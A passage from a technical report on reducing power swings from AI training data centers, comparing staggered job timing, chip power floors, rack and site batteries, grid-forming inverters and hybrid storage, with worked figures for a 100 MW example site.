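Operators can reduce some power swings without using energy on extra computation. When a run starts or resumes, they can start groups of accelerators at different times, which replaces one sudden jump in demand with a series of smaller ones. This only works until the first gradient exchange, when the early groups have to wait for the last.

Separate jobs can stay out of step for longer. Suppose two equal jobs each cause a smooth power swing of amplitude *A* at frequency *f*, and one starts a time Δ*t* after the other. Their combined amplitude is

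$$A_{\text{total}} = 2A\,\left|\cos(\pi f\,\Delta t)\right|$$

With one-second cycles, a delay of half a second cancels the swing completely, since one job's power rises as the other's falls.

Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, simulated this idea for a data center that averaged about 15 MW. Its training jobs cycled about once a second, and its fine-tuning jobs cycled roughly every 1.4 to 3.3 seconds. Every half second, a scheduler predicted the power pattern of each waiting job and chose start times that would cancel the largest swings, delaying no job by more than four seconds.

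| | Earliest possible start | Random delay | Planned delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-square fluctuation, 0.2–2 Hz | 0.79 MW² | 0.26 MW² | 0.20 MW² |
| Standard deviation of power | 0.93 MW | 0.55 MW | 0.49 MW |
| Highest minus lowest power | 4.7 MW | 3.5 MW | 3.2 MW |
| Average wait | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.2 s |

Planned delays reduced the mean-square fluctuation by 74 percent, roughly halving the size of the swings. Random delays alone reduced it by 67 percent. The comparison overstates the benefit of both methods because its baseline, starting jobs at the earliest time, left the one-second cycles closely aligned. Planning would add much less at a site where jobs already start at unrelated times. Compared with random delays, it narrowed the gap between highest and lowest power by only 7 percent.

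Planned offsets may also not last. Two jobs that start exactly out of step, one with steps of 1.00 second and the other with steps of 1.01 seconds, will coincide after about 50 seconds. Such drift eventually makes the timing random, which keeps most of the benefit but loses the part that came from planning.

A shared power limit could undo even that, according to *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, a theoretical study without data from a real site. When total demand nears the limit, a controller slows the jobs that are computing. If it reacts quickly, it spreads out jobs whose peaks coincide by delaying them. If it reacts more than half a step late (1.5 seconds for a 3-second step), it can bring their peaks together. Nearly identical jobs are the most vulnerable. Even with a fast controller, they can form separate groups that make power demand swing at a multiple of the step frequency.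 The study proposes giving jobs slightly different step times as well as different starts, which would slow training a little.

None of this helps a single synchronized run. If the operator makes half of the example's accelerators start each step 0.3 seconds after the others, that half also finishes 0.3 seconds later. The exchange cannot be completed without its gradients, so the early half waits longer. Each step grows from 3 to 3.3 seconds, and all the accelerators still sit idle together for the 0.56 seconds of the exchange. Power falls and rises more gradually but still drops just as far.

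Loosely synchronized training is an exception because the learners' dips in power need not coincide. In DiLoCo, for example, each learner trains alone for many steps. If eight equal learners shared the example site and their timing were unrelated, the typical swing would be about 65 percent smaller than in one lockstep run. For this reason, Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore less synchronous methods, provided the model learns equally well.

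Within a lockstep run, the remaining way to save energy is to overlap more communication with computation, which shortens the power dips, so maintaining a power floor takes less extra energy. Halving the example's dips to 0.28 seconds would cut the extra energy needed for a 90 percent floor from 8.6 to about 4.6 percent.

### How power floors interfere with curtailment

A power floor works against curtailment because it keeps accelerators drawing power when they have no useful work. If the example site paused its run with a 90 percent floor still active, it would draw 93 MW instead of 40 MW and the pause would save almost no power, so the floor has to end soon after training stops.

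The stop delay and the ramp then postpone the drop in power. With a three-minute delay and Alberta's draft ramp limit, the site would need about nine minutes after the last training step to shed its full 60 MW. Fifteen minutes' notice is enough, but the run has to stop about nine minutes before the deadline. The delay and ramp use less than 6 MWh, compared with the 180 MWh that a three-hour pause saves. NVIDIA's controls also include a setting that makes the chip skip the delay and start ramping down immediately. This suits a planned pause, because the operator knows that training will not resume in a few seconds.

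In return, the ramp controls keep demand from dropping by 60 MW at once when an operator stops a run between two steps or when a run crashes. No chip setting can slow the drop if the machines lose power.

Operators also have to coordinate power caps with the floor. To cut 25 MW, the operator caps the example's accelerators at 45 MW. A floor at 90 percent of their rated power would be 63 MW, which is above the cap, so the operator has to lower the floor too.

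Switching the floor off completely during a shortage would cut the site's average power by 7.8 MW, almost a third of the request, without slowing training. However, it would also bring back the 49 MW swings when the grid may be least able to absorb them. A cap avoids most of this conflict because it lowers power during computing and leaves power during the exchange about the same. The swing then shrinks to 24 MW even without a floor, just inside the American Transmission Company's limit.

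An order to cut power without notice conflicts with limits on how fast a site's demand may change, and chip power settings cannot resolve that conflict. In the London trial, the cluster cut its power by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. For a 100 MW site, that would mean a ramp of at least 0.75 MW per second, four and a half times Alberta's draft limit. Accelerators programmed to stay within the limit would need three minutes to make the same cut, so a grid operator that wants emergency cuts within seconds has to exempt them from its ramp rule.

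## Smoothing demand with capacitors and batteries

Storage can fill the dips in a run's power demand without using energy on dummy work. A battery or capacitor charges while the accelerators wait and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies close to the run's average power. This requires no changes to the training software and doesn't slow the run. But a device that suits fast power swings may be almost useless for long curtailments, and vice versa, because the two require opposite properties.

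### Power and energy

A storage device's power rating limits how fast it can charge or discharge, and its energy capacity determines how long it can sustain that rate. Smoothing the swings in a training run's power demand takes a lot of power but very little energy.

Suppose demand drops suddenly by Δ*P*, and the site's draw from the grid may change by at most a share β of its rated power per second. The storage first absorbs the whole drop and then gradually less, so the draw from the grid falls along an exponential curve toward its new level:

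$$P_{\text{grid}}(t) = P_{\text{new}} + \Delta P\,e^{-\beta t}$$

The curve is steepest at the start, where it falls at a rate of βΔ*P*. This stays within the limit because the drop cannot exceed the rated power. The energy absorbed is

$$E = \int_0^\infty \Delta P\,e^{-\beta t}\,dt = \frac{\Delta P}{\beta}$$

An 80 MW drop at 10 percent per second requires 80/0.1 = 800 megajoules of storage, or about 220 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Supplying 25 MW for three hours takes 75 MWh, about 340 times as much energy at less than a third of the power. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula gives the most storage any sequence of rises and falls can require, if the drop used is the largest the equipment can produce.

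A straight ramp at the full 10 MW per second would need only 89 kWh of storage for the same drop, but repeated dips would soon fill the battery. In the 100 MW example, the draw from the grid would climb back to 100 MW between dips, although the run averages only 91 MW, and the battery would have to absorb the surplus of about 8 MW. With the exponential curve, the draw settles around the run's average, and the battery discharges as much energy as it absorbs, apart from losses.

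| Task in the 100 MW example | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the dips between steps | 40 MW | 6 kWh |
| Soften a sudden pause to 10 percent per second | 60 MW | 170 kWh |
| Soften it to Alberta's draft limit | 60 MW | 10 MWh |
| Supply 25 MW for three hours | 25 MW | 75 MWh |

These are minimums, since batteries last longer if they use only part of their capacity. For most smoothing tasks, however, the size of a battery depends on the power it must deliver. A battery that takes 25 minutes to discharge at full power must hold 25 MWh to deliver 60 MW, which is 150 times the energy the second task needs. Capacitors easily deliver the power but store so little energy that they soon fill up or run out.

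### In the power supply, the rack or the yard

A rack's power supplies have room to store little energy. In the GB300, capacitors take up about half of each supply's volume but hold only 65 joules per accelerator, according to NVIDIA. When the company tested the new supplies in a GB200 rack training a language model, peak demand on the grid side fell by 30 percent and most of the rapid fluctuations disappeared. NVIDIA plans to offer the supplies for GB200 racks too.

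Flattening the example's half-second dips would take about 320 joules per accelerator, five times what these capacitors hold. *EasyRider* reports that they can smooth transients of up to about 60 milliseconds. That is enough to cover a brief gap in computing, but most of a half-second dip would still reach the grid unless the chips burned power or a battery took over.

A battery can sit in each rack or at the site's grid connection. The case for the rack starts with the building's own wiring. A battery at the grid connection leaves the full swing running through every cable and transformer between it and the servers. Rack batteries remove the swing before it gets there, and the operator can add them as the cluster grows. They also need no coordination to meet a ramp limit. If each rack *i* keeps its own ramp within a share β of its rated power, the whole site does too:

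$$\left|\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i P_i\right| \leq \beta\sum_i P_{i,\text{rated}}$$

Pooling storage in one site battery saves little capacity in a synchronized run. A site battery can be smaller than the combined rack batteries if the racks' power swings partly cancel, but in a synchronized run they hardly do.

The main argument for putting storage at the site is that it can hold more energy. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* points out that rack capacitors cannot smooth demand over minutes, and that storage in every rack raises each rack's cost and adds ways for it to fail. A site battery can also supply power during a curtailment or an outage. *EasyRider* argues that a failed unit would leave only one rack unsmoothed. That is true if the battery fails, but the design also includes a voltage regulator that carries the rack's entire supply. If the regulator failed, the rack would stop and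 a synchronized run would stall.

Rack storage and site batteries can work together. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews storage from the chip to the grid connection and concludes that effective smoothing needs coordination across all levels. It assigns rack storage to timescales of milliseconds and seconds, and large site batteries to minutes and hours.

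### The EasyRider prototype

*EasyRider*, a Stanford project, is the best-documented rack battery. A filter of coils and capacitors removes fluctuations faster than about 4 Hz, and the regulator holds the rack at a constant 400 volts. A lithium iron phosphate battery handles everything slower. Its control circuit makes the battery's charging current *i<sub>B</sub>* oppose every change in the rack's current *i<sub>R</sub>*:

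$$\frac{di_B}{dt} + \beta\,i_B + \frac{di_R}{dt} = 0$$

If the rack's current suddenly drops, the battery draws the difference as charging current, which then decays at the rate β, producing the exponential curve above. Because the circuit is analog, it doesn't have to wait for software, which may need up to a second to detect a drop from a rack's power readings.

For a repeating swing of frequency *f*, the battery lets through a share

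$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi f/\beta)^2}}$$

At 10 percent per second, about 5 percent of the example's basic 0.33 Hz swing would remain. The full swing would shrink from 49 MW to roughly 2 MW, which is within every utility limit discussed earlier except Alberta's draft. A filter slow enough to meet Alberta's ramp limit would also meet its swing limit, but it would need the 10 MWh of storage shown in the table.

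Losses and small measurement errors make the battery's charge drift. Without correction, the prototype's battery reached 62 percent charge after a few hours. Software checks the charge every five seconds and corrects it with tiny currents. In the prototype, this brought the charge back to 50 percent in about 20 minutes. If the software fails, smoothing continues until the charge drifts too far.

Jensen and colleagues connected their 10 kW prototype to a programmable load that replayed the production trace from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, including the abrupt end of a job. The draw from the supply never changed by more than 10 percent of rated power per second. They report in their hardware paper that the measurements closely matched the simple formula.

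A second test compared the battery with dummy computation on an old server with two Titan X graphics cards, which trained a model of 125 million parameters. The battery used 19 percent less energy than the dummy work. In the hardware paper, Jensen and colleagues appear to describe the same test, but they report that the dummy work used 19 percent more energy than the battery, which would make the saving 16 percent. Both figures probably overstate the saving for a long training run, because the dummy work included a warm-up before training began. In the 100 MW example, completely filling the dips with dummy work raises the site's energy use by 10 percent. Smoothing the same dips with a battery that lost 10 percent of the energy passing through it would raise energy use by less than 1 percent.

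*EasyRider* also models battery aging and estimates that the battery would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity under swings measured on H100s, and about ten years under deeper, more frequent ones. The battery lasts so long in the model because it is far larger than the smoothing requires. It holds 7.4 kWh, while an 8 kW drop at 10 percent per second needs only 0.02 kWh, so each swing uses less than 1 percent of its capacity. Batteries also age while idle, so the 60-year estimate mainly suggests that something other than the swings would wear the battery out first. The team is more cautious in the hardware paper, calling for experiments on battery life and suggesting that supercapacitors or flywheels could do some of the smoothing.

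The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, the parts for a 120 kW GB200 rack would cost $42,000, a little over 1 percent of the rack's estimated price of $3.7 million. The $42,000 excludes assembly and installation, but larger orders and a smaller battery should lower the cost of parts.

A GB200 rack draws 12 times as much power as the prototype can supply, and the team did not try to make the device compact. *EasyRider* attributes the low capacity to a limited research budget and proposes running many units in parallel, as existing power supplies do. That is plausible, but the tests did not include a full rack of modern accelerators or several smoothed racks on one supply, and the results for a 40 MW cluster come from scaling up a smaller trace. Converters can also interact with a building's wiring or the grid, causing problems that a laboratory test of one unit cannot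 rule out. Backup power supplies on Dominion's network, for example, caused a 14.7 Hz oscillation.

### Why site batteries miss part of the swing

A site battery usually measures the load, calculates a response and sends a command to its inverters, which convert between the battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current. Each stage takes time. If the battery copies a swing of frequency *f* perfectly but *T* seconds late, the share that remains is

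$$2\,\left|\sin(\pi f T)\right|$$

| Frequency of the swing | Left if the battery is 10 ms late | Left if it is 100 ms late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 Hz | 2% | 21% |
| 1 Hz | 6% | 62% |
| 3 Hz | 19% | 162% |

A battery that reacts 100 milliseconds late would make a 3 Hz swing larger. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives about that figure as the response time of lithium-ion storage. Its design for sites without a grid connection combines gas turbines with batteries and relies on the chips' own power controls to slow the swings first.

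Faster control can fail when communication is delayed. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) simulates a 300 MW battery that directly copies the load's alternating current. The battery removed the load's swings completely when there was no delay, but could not smooth them effectively with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. One cycle of the 60 Hz current lasts only 16.7 milliseconds, so the battery's current no longer lined up with the load's.

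The team then added software that predicts the present current from the delayed signal. With it, swings shrank from 375 MW to 47 MW, and the steepest ramp fell from 372 to 21 MW per second. When the delay doubled, the swings were still 80 percent smaller. But fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz, a small part of the original load, grew by about a quarter with the shorter delay and doubled with the longer one. In simulations of two other load patterns, they shrank by 77 percent. Turbine shafts can resonate in this range, so an operator should check these frequencies even when the overall result looks good.

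### Letting the battery respond without a signal

A grid-forming inverter avoids much of the delay by holding its own voltage steady, as a generator does. When the site's demand changes, current flows from the battery immediately, before any controller has measured the change. The battery and the grid initially share the change according to how easily current reaches the site from each. If *X* stands for the opposition to alternating current along each path, the battery's share is

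$$\frac{X_{\text{grid}}}{X_{\text{grid}} + X_{\text{battery}}}$$

Tesla (2025), in slides for the Texas grid operator, credits this division between battery and grid with reducing fast variations by more than 70 percent. The result should depend on the strength of the local grid. If a battery absorbs 70 percent of a sudden change at one site, the same battery would absorb 54 percent on a grid twice as strong. Lyu and colleagues cite a range of 40 to 60 percent, depending on grid conditions, from another manufacturer, EPC Power.

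Grid-forming batteries therefore smooth best where the grid is weak, which is also where swings disturb the voltage most. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues' controller, which combines grid-forming with fast copying of the load, reduced one load's swings by 82 percent on a weak grid and 72 percent on a strong one.

*Grid-Forming AI Data Centers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 100 MW site whose grid-forming converters adjust both the computing load and the storage to support the grid. This approach needs some flexibility in the computing load, whereas a battery alone can respond without changing the training run.

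### Combining batteries with supercapacitors

In hybrid storage, a battery handles the slow part of a swing in demand, and a supercapacitor, which reacts faster but holds much less energy, handles the fast part. The simplest controller separates the two parts with a filter. Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025), in *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, added controls that learn from the repeating training cycle. In their simulations, the system reduced both ramps and fluctuations while keeping both devices' charge within a sustainable range.

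*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) describes a test of a hybrid system on a simulated grid with 140 connection points. The controller used short-term predictions to adjust the filter's commands. Swings in generator frequency fell by more than 80 percent at every monitored generator, and the largest fell from 0.0151 to 0.0013 Hz. However, the starting disturbance was already small, and the simulated training load followed a regular pattern, which is easier to predict than a crash.

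Some controllers target the frequencies at which the grid tends to oscillate. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026), from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, chooses a controller's settings by simulating many varied training loads. Targeting these frequencies can use a small supercapacitor efficiently, but it works poorly if the controller targets the wrong one.

Hoang, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) simulated that mistake in *Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation*. Their system had a 40 MW battery and a 20 MW supercapacitor, and the load swung by equal amounts at 0.5 and 1.35 Hz. Halfway through the simulation, the grid's natural frequency moved from 0.5 to 1.35 Hz.

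| Storage control | Amplitude left at the new natural frequency |
|---|---|
| No storage | 11.61 MW |
| Still tuned to 0.5 Hz | 8.78 MW |
| Retuned from live measurements | 2.02 MW |

Retuning took about 20 seconds because the controller first had to collect enough data from the changed grid. By then, a weakly damped oscillation could already have grown close to its full size. A battery like *EasyRider*'s weakens all swings above a very low frequency, so it does not have to be tuned to the grid's natural frequency.

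### One battery, several duties

Operators may also want to use the same battery for purposes that need different levels of charge. Smoothing works best at about half charge, when the battery can both absorb and supply power. For an outage or a curtailment, the battery should be full. SemiAnalysis points out that energy used during a curtailment is no longer available for an outage.

Planning is harder because utilities typically warn of a possible demand peak 24 hours ahead but narrow it to a three-to-six-hour window only about three hours beforehand. If many large sites then charge their batteries at once, they could create a new peak earlier in the day.

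Recharging the battery afterward takes time too. The smoothed example site averages 91 MW. If its connection allows no more than 100 MW, that leaves 9 MW for recharging, and replacing the 75 MWh used in a three-hour curtailment takes more than eight hours. The battery might still be partly empty if a second request came the next morning.

Site batteries are expensive, but they provide far more energy than smoothing needs. SemiAnalysis cites 2024 prices of $38 million to $80 million for a 100 MW battery that lasts two hours, and about twice as much for one that lasts four. Equipping 100 MW of racks at the *EasyRider* prototype's price would cost about $35 million, close to the low end of the two-hour battery's price range. If the example site needed a 60 MW battery to handle a sudden pause, a two-hour model would hold 120 MWh, which is 45 MWh more than the three-hour curtailment requires.

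### Batteries already in use

The best-known installation is at Colossus, xAI's training site in Memphis. *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that the first phase had 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries and a 150 MW grid supply. The figures came from the Greater Memphis Chamber, which described the batteries as backup for outages and periods of high demand. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI got its grid connection faster by agreeing to reduce its power use when asked.

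There seems to be no public record of how much the Memphis batteries reduce the site's power swings. The closest evidence is in Tesla's slides, which compare measurements of power, frequency and mechanical vibration with the batteries off and on, for AI training loads of more than 25 MW. With the batteries off, a generator's output varied widely because its controls could not keep up with the load. These field results are stronger evidence than a simulation, but they come from Tesla, which sells the batteries.

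Tesla has also claimed a reduction of up to 90 percent but, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla targets AI data centers with Megapack as grid strain fears grow*, had not explained how it measured that figure or how large the systems were. The 70 percent figure in the slides is safer for planning. A 70 percent reduction would cut the example's 49 MW swing to about 15 MW, but only if it also applied to the example's slower swings.

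Larger installations are planned. *ON.Energy and Crusoe partner on UPS technology for US data centres* (Bonner, 2026) reports an agreement to install 5 GW of battery-backed power supplies at several large US campuses. ON.Energy, the supplier, claims that its system protects the servers from grid disturbances and the grid from the servers (Canary Media, *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely*).

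### Carrying a run to a clean pause

A battery can also give a training run time to save its progress when the grid operator orders a power cut without warning. The site can reduce its draw from the grid at once while the battery keeps the machines on. The run finishes its step, writes a checkpoint and stops, and the site can then switch the machines off without losing any training.

If the site must cut its grid draw to zero, the battery needs

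$$E = P_{\text{work}}\,T_{\text{step}} + P_{\text{idle}}\,T_{\text{write}}$$

The accelerators idle while storage receives the checkpoint, so the second term uses the paused site's 40 MW. For a one-trillion-parameter model with 3-second steps, the storage speeds discussed earlier give:

| Storage speed | Time to write 14 TB | Battery energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GB/s | 7 s | 0.2 MWh |
| 250 GB/s | 56 s | 0.7 MWh |
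| 40 GB/s | 5 min 50 s | 4.0 MWh |

Even the slowest case needs only about a twentieth of the energy required to supply 25 MW for the whole curtailment, but the battery must be able to deliver 100 MW for the first few seconds.

Many sites may already have enough battery capacity for this. SemiAnalysis says the batteries in a data center's uninterruptible power supply typically last about five minutes. At 100 MW, that is 8.3 MWh, twice what the slowest write needs. The batteries would have to supply the storage system and network as well as the servers, and they would need recharging before they could cover another outage. The operator would also have to switch off any power floor on the chips, because a 90 percent floor would raise the energy needed for the slowest write to 9 MWh, more than the batteries hold.

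Data centers routinely switch to battery power when the grid fails. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun, 2026) simulated a site with grid-forming batteries, and the site ran without interruption when the grid disconnected. No published test seems to combine this switch with saving a large training run.

How much the battery helps depends on how large a power cut is ordered. A request for 25 MW doesn't require the battery, because the run can pause in memory. If the site has to shut down completely without notice, the battery saves the 9.5 minutes of training that an abrupt stop loses on average. It cannot shorten the restart, but it can make demand return more gradually if the operator recharges it before training resumes.
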